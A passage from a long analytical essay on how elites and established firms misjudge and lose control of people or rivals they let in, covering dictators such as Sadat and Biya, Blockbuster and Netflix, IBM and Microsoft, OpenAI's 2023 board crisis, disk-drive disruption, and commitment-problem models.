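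## Data on leaders who outgrew the elites that installed them

Political scientists have compiled records on several hundred dictators who have ruled since 1946, so they can count outcomes instead of comparing a handful of cases. They call it *personalization* when a leader takes power from the elites who were meant to constrain the office. The records cover appointments, purges, new parties and coups, but not what the elites expected when they installed the leader. Researchers therefore can't use these data to distinguish an elite that never hoped to constrain its leader from one that was certain it could.

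### How often insiders remove a leader

Elites often remove their leaders. According to the political scientist Milan Svolik, roughly two-thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by non-constitutional means. Regime insiders removed 205 of those 303 leaders, and popular uprisings removed only 32. Insiders removed a little under half of all dictators in the period, far more than one would guess from the famous cases.

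The insiders who removed a leader were not always the ones who had installed him, and the number of removals depends heavily on the definition of a coup. Svolik includes any removal by insiders, such as the Soviet leadership's dismissal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), count only overthrows by members of the regime's own military. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a draft thesis, cites one dataset with about 145 irregular exits of all kinds from 1945 to 2015, and another with 245 removals by coup alone from 1950 to 2024.

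### How researchers measure personalization

The usual measure also comes from Geddes and her co-authors, who answered eight questions about every dictatorship for each year from 1946 to 2010. Four are about the security forces: whether the leader personally controls them, promotes officers for loyalty, has created a paramilitary force or guard loyal to himself, and imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial. The other four are about civilian power: whether high office depends on loyalty to the leader, whether he has created a new party, whether he chooses the party's executive committee, and whether that committee does anything besides approve his decisions. A statistical model like those used to estimate pupils' ability from their test answers combines the eight answers into a score from 0 to 1.

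The score covers only dictatorships, so a leader who was elected and then destroyed a democracy appears in the data only after the country has become a dictatorship. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that researchers should study how power gradually concentrates in one person across all types of regime.

The score also has no threshold above which a leader counts as having escaped control, so it can't be used to calculate what share of leaders achieved personal rule. The nearest substitute is a count in Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* of dictators who did any of the eight things on the list. Of 466 dictators, 93 never did any. The other four-fifths did at least one, but promoting loyal officers was enough to be counted.

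Most leaders made no further moves after their opening. Of the 287 who began on the military side with one of the six most common openings (four single moves and two pairs), 196 never made another move on that side. On the civilian side, the same was true of 153 out of 209. The 196 stayed in office for 6.7 years on average, so some of them may have run out of time rather than accepted limits.

Khrushchev's colleagues chose Leonid Brezhnev to replace him. Brezhnev lasted 18 years, the longest of the 93 leaders recorded as making no move. He took the post of head of state from Nikolai Podgorny in 1977, but none of the eight questions covers this, so in the data he looks like a leader whose colleagues contained him.

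The order of the moves seems to matter, though probably less than the averages suggest. The seven leaders whose first move was a purge of officers and nothing else lasted 3.7 years on average, while the 29 who purged as a second move lasted 16. But those 29 had waited almost six years before purging, and a leader who fell sooner could not have joined the group. The purges may therefore not be the reason they lasted longer.

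### Small steps and large ones

Cheung (2024), in *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*, a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, argues that elites who could remove a leader let him gain power because he takes it in small steps. A coup works only if enough people join it, and each plotter has to guess what the others will do. Abolishing his own term limit would alarm everyone at once, whereas dismissing a single minister hurts one man and pleases whoever gets the job. The dismissal may also break up a working relationship that a plot would have needed. By the time the leader tries something bigger, the elites are less able to act together.

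Cheung sorts leaders' methods into three strategies, from the least to the most disruptive.

| Strategy | What the data count | Who loses by it |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel management | Above-average reshuffling of the cabinet; military and other purges | A few individuals |
| Institutional restructuring | A new ruling party, paramilitary force or other counterweight to the army | Existing organisations |
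| Appropriation | The leader holding two or more top posts; relatives in power | The elite as a whole |

The study covers 386 leaders in 113 countries from 1946 to 2004. In any year a leader either uses or does not use each of the three strategies, which gives eight possible states. Cheung fits a Markov model, which estimates the probability of moving from each state to each other state in the following year. The model assumes that the leader's next state depends only on his present one.

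A leader using none of the strategies had a 68% chance of still using none a year later, and about a 28% chance of using only personnel management. A leader using all three had a 93% chance of still using all three. Leaders moved between similar combinations of strategies much more often than between very different ones. Cheung concludes that small seizures of power enable larger ones.

The figures fit this conclusion but don't require it, because leaps would be rare even if the strategies were unrelated. If a leader had a 10% chance each year of switching each of the three strategies on or off, independently of the others, a particular strategy would change alone in 8.1% of years (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9), and all three would change together in only 0.1%. The coding also creates some of the persistence, because a new paramilitary force is counted again in every later year that it exists under the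 same leader. None of the eight states represents losing office, so leaders who overreached and fell drop out of the data.

A bigger problem is that 161 of the 328 leaders whose first year Cheung tabulates were already in a state that included appropriation, supposedly the riskiest strategy. Many presidents automatically become commander-in-chief or party chairman, so some of these leaders may have received their second post with the first rather than seized it. Cheung's case studies support the argument better because they show who did what, and in which order.

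### Sadat and his colleagues

Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, died in September 1970. None of the leading factions could install its own candidate, so they settled on Anwar Sadat, whom they considered a yes-man and a stopgap. Henry Kissinger, then the American national security adviser, called him a political clown, and some American diplomats expected him to last only a few weeks in power.

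Sadat's colleagues did not rely only on his supposed weakness. According to Cheung, they attached five conditions to his nomination:

- One-man rule of the kind Nasser had practised would end.
- The leading committees of the Arab Socialist Union (ASU), the only legal party, would decide all key issues by majority vote.
- Parliament would vote on major issues.
- The president would not take over the prime minister's duties.
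- Ministers would make the decisions in their own departments.

This was a containment plan, and it is the kind of evidence about expectations that the large datasets lack.

At first the plan to control Sadat worked. In November 1970 the ASU's executive committee rejected his proposals to liberalise the economy by 12 votes to 3. In February 1971 it did not invite him when it met to discuss the ceasefire on the Suez Canal.

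Sadat had meanwhile chosen Mahmoud Fawzi, a retired diplomat with no following, as prime minister and begun making offers to men just below the top. He promised the war ministry to General Muhammad Sadiq, the chief of staff, and the interior ministry to Mamdouh Salem, a policeman who governed Alexandria. In December he pleased landowners with a decree returning property that Nasser's government had taken.

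In May 1971 Sadat dismissed Ali Sabri, a vice-president and his most powerful rival in the ASU, and then Sharawi Gomaa, the interior minister. The defence minister and several others resigned in protest, apparently expecting the government to collapse. Sadat accepted their resignations, accused them of plotting a coup and had them arrested. He gave the defence ministry to Sadiq and the interior ministry to Salem.

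Sadat took longer to dismantle the ruling party, the Arab Socialist Union (ASU). In 1972 and 1973 he kept reshuffling and purging its leaders so that they could not build lasting networks. From 1974 he encouraged left, centre and right groupings within it, and in 1976 he turned them into separate parties. He dissolved the ASU in 1977 and founded his own party in 1978.

Sadat dealt with people first and institutions later, as Cheung's theory predicts. But his decisive step was large and fast, since he removed nearly all his main rivals within eight months of taking office. They had relied on their majority in a committee, much as Papen and Hugenberg relied on theirs in the cabinet. But Sadat could still dismiss ministers, and once he had the chief of staff on his side, his rivals had no way to resist. Cheung contrasts Sadat with Saddam Hussein, who had run much of Iraq's government for years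 before he became president in July 1979 and was secure enough to start purging his party's leadership within days.

Vietnam's Communists were more successful at controlling Le Kha Phieu, another compromise candidate without a base of his own. As general secretary he tried to change the party's rules so that he could also be president. Three retired leaders lobbied the Central Committee against him, and he lost his post in 2001. His bid for a second office was the kind of large, obvious move that, on Cheung's account, provokes resistance. But the Vietnamese party was also a much older and stronger organisation than the ASU.

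### Waiting for someone else to act

Elites may also free ride, with each group holding back because it expects another to do the dangerous work of resisting the leader. A 2026 article tests this idea on 2,515 observations, each covering one dictatorship in one year. It compares armies with ruling parties and counts "reshuffling" coup attempts, in which insiders try to replace the leader but keep the regime. Failed attempts count because they also show that elites resisted. A year may pass without an attempt because elites are content or because they cannot organise, and the statistical model (a zero-inflated Poisson regression) allows for both.

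The army and the party each attempt fewer coups when the other is stronger. In the model, the probability of at least one military coup attempt is above 50% when the party has little or no power and almost zero when the party is strong.

A further test uses the army's reliance on tanks and armoured vehicles. These are slow and conspicuous in a city, so an army that depends on them finds coups harder, and party leaders have less reason to wait for the army. A one-standard-deviation increase in this reliance is associated with a 12% increase in the likelihood of a party-led attempt.

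Distrust between the groups could explain the main result equally well. Officers may hold back because they fear that a strong party would side with the leader against them. Kaire (2024), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, makes the similar point that elites who look strong may want different things and so fail to agree on when or how to oppose the leader. The result for tanks counts somewhat against distrust as the explanation, because an army that is badly equipped to stage a coup may still be able to defend a leader against one. In both explanations, adding a second powerful group to a regime can make the first less likely to act.

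### When removal fails

About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, uses 139 of these failures to measure how a leader's power changes afterwards. A dictator's personalization score rises by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt, and by 0.06 when he survives one. The paper's main model predicts an increase from 0.37 to 0.50 within two years of a failed coup.

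A failed coup shows the leader who his enemies are, and for a while it removes the threat of another. The elites who stayed out of it also have more reason to support him, because they have seen that a rival faction might replace them.

Muammar Gaddafi came to power in Libya in 1969 at the head of a council of twelve officers. By 1974 he had given up the premiership and his remaining administrative duties. In 1975 some members of the council and other officers tried to overthrow him. He cut the council to five members, abolished it in 1977, and filled sensitive army and security posts with men from his tribe and later his family.

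Average personalization scores fell slightly in the three years before failed coups, which makes it less likely that leaders who were already seizing power provoked them. The increase after the failed attempts is concentrated in control of the security forces. The estimated effect is smaller and statistically weak over a leader's whole tenure.

Timoneda and colleagues found no similar surge after failed assassinations or the outbreak of civil wars, which they treat as threats from outside the regime. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues, however, that civil wars also give dictators an opportunity to personalize power.

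Elites who realise late that they have misjudged a leader have no safe way to correct the mistake. He may keep gathering power if they do nothing, and a coup attempt has about a one-in-two chance of failing and leaving him stronger.

### Hand-picked successors

None of these studies counts hand-picked successors or the share of them who turned on their patrons. Geddes and colleagues provide only weak evidence through the way they code regimes. They normally treat a peaceful handover within a ruling party as a continuation of the same regime. They made an exception in only a handful of cases, where the new leader drastically changed the ethnic, religious, regional or tribal base of the ruling group. Such complete breaks therefore seem to be rare, although a successor could ruin his patron without going that far.

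Paul Biya of Cameroon is one of the exceptions. Ahmadou Ahidjo, the first president, resigned in November 1982 in favour of Biya, his prime minister, but stayed on as head of the ruling party. Ahidjo was a Muslim from the north and Biya a Christian from the south, and Biya soon began to concentrate power in his own small ethnic group. The two men fell out in 1983 and Ahidjo went into exile. In April 1984 members of the presidential guard, many of them northerners, tried and failed to overthrow Biya. Biya won an eighth term in 2025, at 92.

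José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola also kept the party leadership when he handed the presidency to João Lourenço in September 2017. Within two months Lourenço had dismissed dos Santos's daughter as head of the state oil company, and the next year the authorities jailed dos Santos's son. Dmitry Medvedev, whom Vladimir Putin chose as Russia's president in 2008, gave the office back four years later. Putin had made himself prime minister in the meantime and kept the loyalty of the security services, whereas Ahidjo and dos Santos had kept little beyond the leadership of their parties.

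## Established companies and new competitors

Companies lose out to upstarts too. Those listed on a stock exchange have to tell investors about their plans, debts and losses every year, so researchers can compare what managers said afterwards with what their companies reported at the time.

### Blockbuster and Netflix

In 2000 Blockbuster was a $6 billion company with almost 9,000 video rental shops. Netflix was two years old, had about 100 employees and sent DVDs by post to 300,000 subscribers. In *CEO Reed Hastings on how Netflix beat Blockbuster* (2020), Hastings describes how he and his co-founder, Marc Randolph, went to Blockbuster's headquarters in Dallas and offered to sell Netflix and then run Blockbuster's online rentals. Blockbuster's chief executive, John Antioco, listened, nodded and asked the price, which was $50 million, then declined.

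Accounts of Netflix's offer to sell itself to Blockbuster differ. Mollman's *Blockbuster ‘laughed us out of the room,’ recalls Netflix cofounder* (2023) gives Randolph's version in its title. Hastings doesn't mention anyone laughing at the meeting, but says that in bed that night he pictured all 60,000 Blockbuster employees laughing. Antioco denies that he was there. According to Frankel's *Blockbuster's Famous 2002 Netflix Rebuff*, Antioco says that Netflix's executives came to discuss a licensing deal and made an off-the-cuff offer to sell when the talks stalled. All three men have reputations to protect, but they agree that Netflix offered itself for sale and Blockbuster did not take the offer seriously.

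In *The book that plunged Netflix into controversy* (Wagner, 2012), the journalist Gina Keating, who wrote a book about Netflix, explained why Blockbuster underestimated its rival. Blockbuster had about 20 million active customers, and its executives had a forecast from the research firm Kagan that online rental would never attract more than three or four million people. They could not see why anyone would wait for the post with a Blockbuster nearby, and they thought they could copy the service if they wanted to.

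The forecast was badly wrong, since Netflix alone had 6.7 million subscribers by mid-2007. But turning down the offer was not obviously foolish, because Netflix lost $57 million in 2000, more than it was asking for the whole company. Randolph told Ferriss, in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, that Amazon had hinted at a price of only $10 million to $15 million when Netflix was less than a year old. Blockbuster also had its own internet plans. In July 2000 it signed a 20-year agreement with Enron to deliver films over broadband, but the deal collapsed within a year.

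By 2002 Blockbuster was watching Netflix closely. Antioco hinted in April that he might offer a similar subscription, and CNN Money (2002) reported that tests would begin that summer. According to RetailWire's *Blockbuster Challenges Netflix* (2002), a spokeswoman still said that most customers chose films on impulse, which would favour shops. Blockbuster also bought a small online rental firm for $1 million. According to Commoncog's *Blockbuster vs Netflix*, Blockbuster's general counsel asked the man he was putting in charge of the firm what he needed to "make this beat Netflix".

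Blockbuster launched its own postal rental service in mid-2004 and dropped the late fees that customers hated at the start of 2005. The fees had brought in $250 million to $300 million a year, according to GlobeSt's *Blockbuster Asserts Strategy* (2005), and Wall Street analysts criticised chief executive John Antioco for abandoning them. He replied that active membership was growing for the first time in almost two years.

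Antioco's most effective move was Total Access, which from November 2006 let online subscribers swap their discs in a shop for free rentals. Blockbuster had 2.2 million online subscribers at the end of that year, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* for 2006. In the second quarter of 2007, Netflix's total slipped from 6.8 million to 6.74 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Subscribers drop Netflix; revenue falls*. Hastings blamed "intense competition" in the company's published results (Netflix, 2007), though its profit was close to a record. Antioco says the two companies held serious merger talks early that year.

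This success was expensive for Blockbuster, whose *Form 10-K* for 2007 put the cost of the free swaps at about $140 million and reported that the company had moved many customers from its shops to the postal service. Online rentals brought in only $248 million in 2006, compared with $2.79 billion from rentals in shops, according to Multichannel News' *Blockbuster Finish for Antioco*. James Keyes, who replaced Antioco in July 2007, changed the prices and cut the advertising, and many of the subscribers who cost the company most left or went back to the shops. The *Form 10-K* shows that Keyes had cut Total Access back but not ended it by the end of the year, although Antioco says it was gone by then.

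Blockbuster's debt limited how long it could compete. In 2004, before separating from its parent company Viacom, Blockbuster paid its shareholders $5 a share, or about $900 million. Its long-term debt rose that year from $75 million to $1.1 billion, and its interest payments exceeded its operating profit in both 2006 and 2007. In September 2010 it filed for bankruptcy, listing assets of $1.02 billion and debts of $1.46 billion, according to Advanced Television's *Blockbuster files for Chapter 11* (2010). Netflix had 15 million subscribers by then. The Washington Times' *Blockbuster files bankruptcy protection* also blames Redbox, which rented out DVDs from almost 27,000 vending machines.

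Blockbuster misjudged Netflix's capability in 2000, but it had years to correct the mistake and partly did so. Jim Keyes, its later chief executive, had less excuse for dismissing Netflix in December 2008, when it had more than nine million subscribers. He told the investment site The Motley Fool that neither Redbox nor Netflix was "even on the radar screen" as a competitor.

### IBM and Microsoft

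In 1980 IBM, then the world's largest computer company, wanted to bring out a personal computer quickly, so it bought most of the parts and software from other firms. On 6 November it signed a contract with Microsoft, a firm of about 40 people, for an operating system and several programming languages, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on November 6th*. Microsoft had no operating system to sell, so it bought one called 86-DOS from a small Seattle company and adapted it.

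Microsoft's founder Bill Gates insisted on licensing the software to IBM instead of selling it. Accounts of the price differ. *The IBM PC, Part 3* (2012) says Microsoft expected a royalty on every copy. Gates wrote in *The Road Ahead* (1995) that IBM paid a low one-time fee to use the system on as many machines as it liked, but got neither an exclusive licence nor control over later versions. He added that Microsoft had planned to make its money from other manufacturers. Gates knew the terms because he had signed the contract, but by 1995 he also had good reason to make his success look planned. Microsoft licensed the system to more than 70 other companies within a year, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Microsoft signs contract with IBM to create MS-DOS*.

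IBM agreed partly because it wanted the software to be Microsoft's product, according to Jack Sams, who handled the early talks for IBM and later spoke to Gates's biographers James Wallace and Jim Erickson. Other firms had sued IBM for allegedly stealing their code, and it did not want its programmers working on code that belonged to somebody else. The American government had also been suing IBM since 1969 for monopolising the computer market. And the stakes looked small, since IBM's planners reportedly expected to sell only about 240,000 of the machines in five years.

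IBM recognized Microsoft's ability but wrongly thought that it would still control the personal computer itself. Gates told PC Magazine that it was extremely unusual for IBM to let a supplier "shape the definition of the machine". IBM had its brand, its sales force and the copyright on the BIOS, a small built-in program that connected the operating system to the hardware. But in 1982 Compaq, a new company, announced a compatible machine with a BIOS that its engineers had written without copying IBM's. Manufacturers could now buy the operating system from Microsoft and sell machines that ran the same programs as IBM's. In 1987 IBM tried to regain control with a new hardware design and a new operating system, OS/2, which it was developing with Microsoft. Most buyers stayed with the older standard, and Microsoft soon put its effort into Windows.

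IBM's licensing deal with Microsoft is a good example of misjudged control, although most of the evidence about what IBM expected comes from Microsoft's side and from one IBM negotiator years later. Even an exclusive licence might not have protected IBM, because rival manufacturers could have looked for another operating system.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

In the autumn of 2023 a six-member board had full legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The board ran a non-profit that controlled the commercial company, and its directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission of making AI benefit humanity. No investor had a seat on the board, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

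On Friday 17 November four directors dismissed Altman and removed his ally Greg Brockman as chairman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no details. They had told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement. Brockman resigned the same day.

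By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman their own research laboratory, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them there. Sutskever signed it too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed on the board.

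The directors had worried about how Altman would react, but they seem to have thought much less about everyone else. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that they had kept their plan secret because they were sure he would do everything in his power to stop them if he heard of it. Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with him. He said he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

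WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate, reached a similar conclusion in March 2024. It found that the directors had acted within their authority and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. OpenAI published only a summary, on the day it announced that Altman was rejoining the board. The summary therefore deserves some caution, but it agrees with the sworn testimony of a man who had voted the other way.

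If the directors had refused to give in, they would have controlled a company with almost no staff, while Microsoft had the staff and a licence to much of the technology. Sutskever testified that when executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed, Toner answered that this might be consistent with its mission. Most of her colleagues were evidently unwilling to take that risk. The board, like Kerensky in October 1917, learned who would obey it only after it had started the conflict.

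Boards often dismiss chief executives, and the dismissals usually last. Investors forced out Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick in June 2017, for example, and he never got the job back. Altman's position was unusual because a single rich company was willing to hire him and nearly everyone who worked for him.

### Disk drives and the theory of disruption

The best-known theory of why strong companies lose to weak ones comes from Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School. For *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he traced almost every company that made computer disk drives between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s. The industry was convenient to study because its products changed quickly and a trade publication recorded each model.

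Established companies usually led in improving existing kinds of drive, even when this was technically difficult. They did much worse when a smaller drive appeared, although smaller drives mostly used familiar parts. Each new size held less data than the old one, so the established companies' customers did not want it.

| New drive | What it could store at first | What established customers wanted | Who bought it instead |
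|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch, late 1970s | 10–40 megabytes | 300–400 megabytes, for mainframes | Makers of minicomputers |
| 5.25-inch, 1980 | 5–10 megabytes | 40–60 megabytes, for minicomputers | Makers of desktop computers |
| 3.5-inch, mid-1980s | 20 megabytes | 40–60 megabytes, for desktops | Makers of portable computers |

Capacity then grew faster than customers' needs. Within a few years the smaller drives could store enough for the older market too, and their makers moved into it with years of experience and lower costs. Christensen called this *disruptive innovation*, in which a product starts out worse by the usual standards, finds buyers who value something else about it, and improves until it takes over the main market.

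Seagate, the leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, had working 3.5-inch prototypes in 1985. Its sales staff showed them to existing customers such as IBM, who were not interested, and managers shelved the project. Conner Peripherals, a new firm started by former employees of Seagate and another drive maker, then sold 3.5-inch drives to Compaq for its portables. Seagate's managers had consulted their customers, as good managers should, but did not anticipate how soon those customers would change their minds.

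Christensen later applied the theory to Netflix. Mollman quotes his view that Blockbuster might have been right to ignore Netflix, because at first it appealed mainly to early owners of DVD players, online shoppers and film buffs who did not care about new releases. Streaming then made Netflix attractive to Blockbuster's main customers.

The historian Jill Lepore attacked the theory in *The New Yorker* in June 2014, arguing that Christensen had chosen cases that suited him and stopped each story at a convenient moment. Seagate, for example, had introduced 3.5-inch drives a few years late but recovered, and in 1997 it was the largest company in the industry. She also noted that a "disruptive growth fund" based on Christensen's ideas opened in 2000 and lost 64% of its value within a year, while the Nasdaq, the main index of technology shares, lost half. The fund is weak evidence, because most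 people who bought technology shares in 2000 lost heavily. Seagate is a stronger example, because it shows that coming late to a disruptive product was not always fatal.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory of disruption more systematically in the *MIT Sloan Management Review* in 2015. They asked 79 experts on the industries concerned about 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had presented as disruption. The experts judged whether four parts of the theory were true of each case: incumbents had been steadily improving their products, the improvements had gone beyond what customers needed, incumbents could have responded but did not, and they had floundered as a result. Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four.

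This result doesn't show that incumbents seldom ignore new products, because requiring all four parts of the theory to be true is a demanding test. If each part were true in 55% of cases, independently of the others, all four would be true together in about 9% (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55). But the 77 cases were chosen to illustrate the theory and should have been its best examples. The experts often gave more ordinary reasons for an incumbent's decline, such as costs left over from better times or a change in the economics of the whole industry. Blockbuster had similar problems with its debt and its thousands of shops.

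In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), Mitsuru Igami used data on disk drive manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 to study why established companies were slower than newcomers to adopt the 3.5-inch drive. One possible reason is *cannibalisation*, in which an established company's new product takes sales from its old one, so the company gains less than a newcomer would. But launching early can keep rivals out, which gives established companies a reason to hurry. They may also have higher or lower costs than newcomers.

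Igami built a model in which each company decides every year whether to adopt the new drive, stay as it is or leave the industry, and estimated the costs that best explained what the companies did. He found that established companies could innovate more cheaply than newcomers and had strong reasons to get in first. But cannibalisation held them back, explaining at least 57% of the gap between their adoption of the new drive and the newcomers'.

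This fits an idea Kenneth Arrow set out in 1962, that incumbents have less to gain from an innovation than newcomers do because it would replace profits they already earn. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model of growth, incumbents leave research to outsiders for this reason.

### The challengers who fail or sell

The disk drive industry is famous for the failure of its incumbents, but most of its newcomers failed too. By 1995, all 17 companies in Christensen's data for 1976 had failed or been acquired, except IBM's drive business. Another 129 companies entered the industry in those years, and 109 of them failed. An incumbent that predicted failure for every newcomer would have been right more than four times in five.

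New businesses in general do somewhat better. About a fifth close within a year and about half within five years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Few of them are trying to displace an established company, since most are restaurants, building firms and the like. Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow measured newcomers' contribution more directly in *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (2019), using data on American businesses from 1983 to 2013. They inferred that most productivity growth came from existing firms, and that those firms' improvements to their own products mattered more than one firm taking over another's market.

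Some failed challengers had looked more dangerous than the ones people remember. Keating recalls that when Netflix bet on the DVD, it faced a rival format called DIVX, which had about $100 million and several film studios behind it but disappeared in 1999.

Many successful challengers never replace an incumbent because an incumbent buys them first. Most venture-backed American start-ups that earn a return for their investors now do so by being sold to another company, whereas in the early 1990s they more often listed their shares on a stock exchange. Governments can seldom contain their opponents by buying them.

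In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma tracked more than 16,000 drug projects. Acquired projects were about 23% less likely to continue if the buyer already had a similar drug than if it did not. Drug projects often fail for scientific reasons, but the drop was larger where the buyer faced little competition or the patent on its own drug had many years left, which suggests that it was protecting existing profits. The researchers estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were made to end a rival project. Many of these deals fell just below the size at which companies had to notify the competition authorities.

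An incumbent may buy a challenger and keep its product, just to stop it from becoming a competitor. Facebook paid $1 billion in 2012 for Instagram, which had 13 employees. Shortly before, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written in an email to his finance director that "what we're really buying is time". The email shows that he saw the danger before anyone knew how large Instagram would become, and he paid a price that many people then thought absurd.

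Buying Instagram did not protect Facebook, now called Meta, from every new competitor. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the American government's attempt to undo that deal and the later purchase of WhatsApp. He found that the government had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, in large part because it now competed with TikTok. TikTok's Chinese owner had been founded a month before the Instagram deal.

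### Misperception or reluctance

An invented example shows why it is hard to separate an incumbent's misperception of a rival from its reluctance to undercut its own business. Suppose a company earns $100 million from its existing product but would earn only $60 million if a rival succeeded with a new one. It could keep the rival out by launching the new product first. This would cost $20 million and raise its earnings only to $110 million, because most buyers would be its existing customers, so it would be left with $90 million. If the rival has a probability *p* of succeeding, waiting leaves the company with an average of $(100 − 40*p*) million. Launching is better only if *p* is above 25%.

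A company that correctly puts the chance at 10% should therefore wait. If the true chance is 40% but managers think it is 10%, they will also wait, and outsiders will be unable to tell the two companies apart. Cannibalisation sets the threshold for acting, but managers still have to judge whether the chance is above it. They may find a low estimate easier to believe when a high one would mean wrecking a profitable business.

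Igami assumes that companies forecast the industry correctly on average, so his model can't detect this kind of error. His figure of 57% therefore shows that rational reluctance could account for most of the delay, but the rest of the gap is not a measure of misperception. Christensen's account of Seagate also supports reluctance, although he puts more weight on listening to customers than on protecting sales. For product markets, the evidence favours reluctance as the larger cause, and incumbents mostly misjudged how fast the upstart would improve. Both causes affected Blockbuster. Its executives underrated Netflix in 2000, but by 2007 they had a service that was taking subscribers from Netflix, and they cut that service back because it was losing money and drawing customers out of their own shops.

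In the other two cases, IBM and OpenAI's board overestimated how much control their legal rights gave them. IBM relied on a contract and a copyright, and the board relied on its power to dismiss. Reluctance explains much less here, because IBM was not protecting an existing personal computer operating system when it let Microsoft keep the rights to one, and OpenAI's directors had no sales to lose by finding out what the staff would do.

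## Why careful incumbents may admit an upstart they cannot later remove

By 2007 Blockbuster's managers could see what Netflix was doing but held back, mainly because fighting it cost too much. Politicians can have similar reasons for letting a rival grow. Economists and political scientists have built models in which incumbents understand an upstart fairly well, choose sensibly and still lose power.

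### Choosing between two dangers

Suppose a government that excludes an upstart has a 40% chance of losing power to a third party, such as a revolutionary movement or a rival general. If it admits the upstart, their combined followers remove that threat, and the government keeps power as long as it can control the upstart. Excluding the upstart gives the government a 60% chance of keeping power, so it should admit the upstart if it thinks its chance of keeping control is above 60%.

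Ministers who put that chance at 70% will admit the upstart. If the true figure is 50%, they have cut their own chance of survival from 60% to 50%. An error of this size is harmful only when the decision is close. Ministers who believed 90% when the true figure was 70% would have been just as far off, but admitting the upstart would still have been the better choice.

Incumbents can also misjudge the third party. If the third party's true chance of winning is 20%, admitting the upstart makes sense only when the chance of keeping control of it is above 80%. An upstart and its friends therefore gain by exaggerating the danger from the third party, as Papen may have done when he warned Hindenburg of civil war.

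Losing power to the upstart may also be worse than losing it to the third party. If keeping power is worth 1, losing it to the third party 0, and losing it to a vengeful upstart −0.5, the government now needs a 73% chance of keeping control before it should admit the upstart. Control also has to last. A government with a 95% chance of controlling its partner in any one year has only about a 60% chance of doing so for ten years in a row.

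In the best-known theory of concessions under threat, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites extend the vote to avoid a revolution (*A Theory of Political Transitions*, 2001). Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck (2023), in *Political Dynasties in Defense of Democracy*, cite a study that uses Britain's Reform Act of 1832 as an example. Reform was a gamble for the landed families who dominated Parliament at the time, but they kept much of their power for decades.

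Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why the elite extends the vote to the poor instead of promising to treat them better. Everyone knows the elite could break that promise once the threat of revolution had passed. Incumbents who admit an upstart face the same problem, because the upstart could later break its promises to them.

### Why an upstart's promises carry no weight

The political scientist James Fearon analysed such promises between states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In a *commitment problem*, a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. The promise may be sincere when made, but the other side cannot enforce it later.

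Suppose an upstart has a strength of 20, which doubles every year, and incumbents can remove it only while its strength is below 50. It reaches 40 after one year and 80 after two, passing 50 after about 16 months. Incumbents who review its strength once a year have two chances to act, at 20 and at 40. If their information is a year out of date, they will read 40 when its strength is already 80, so they must act by the time they read 20.

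Now suppose that power is worth 10 a year for ten years, and that the incumbents would lose 20 by removing the upstart. If they remove it at once, they keep 80. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the incumbents 90 and the upstart 10. But most of the incumbents' 90 would come after the second year, when the upstart could take everything. They can count only on the first two years, worth 20, so they should refuse the deal and fight.

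Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces this kind of breakdown to large and rapid shifts in power. If the upstart's strength grew by only 10% a year, it would take almost ten years to reach 50. The incumbents could concede a little each year, and each loss might be too small to fight over. They could lose most of what they had this way without making an obvious mistake.

The argument so far favors crushing fast-growing upstarts early, but it favors tolerance when incumbents cannot tell which upstarts will grow. Suppose only one in ten doubles each year, while the rest stay at 20 and do no harm. Incumbents lose 20 each time if they remove every upstart. If they leave them all alone, they lose 80 in one case out of ten, or 8 on average. The best policy is to wait a year and remove only those that have doubled, for an average loss of 2. Incumbents who cannot do that should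 still leave upstarts alone rather than remove them all, even though one in ten will ruin them.

Magaloni argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that dictators' offers to share power with their supporters are often not credible, because dictators cannot bind themselves not to abuse loyal friends. She looks at how ruling parties and elections can reduce this problem. Hugenberg had only Hitler's word that the cabinet would stay the same, and he could rely on it only while Hindenburg was willing to dismiss Hitler for breaking it.

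### Waiting for a colleague to resist

The policy of waiting a year works only if somebody then acts quickly. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a precise version of free riding called the *volunteer's dilemma*, in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but each person does better if someone else does it.

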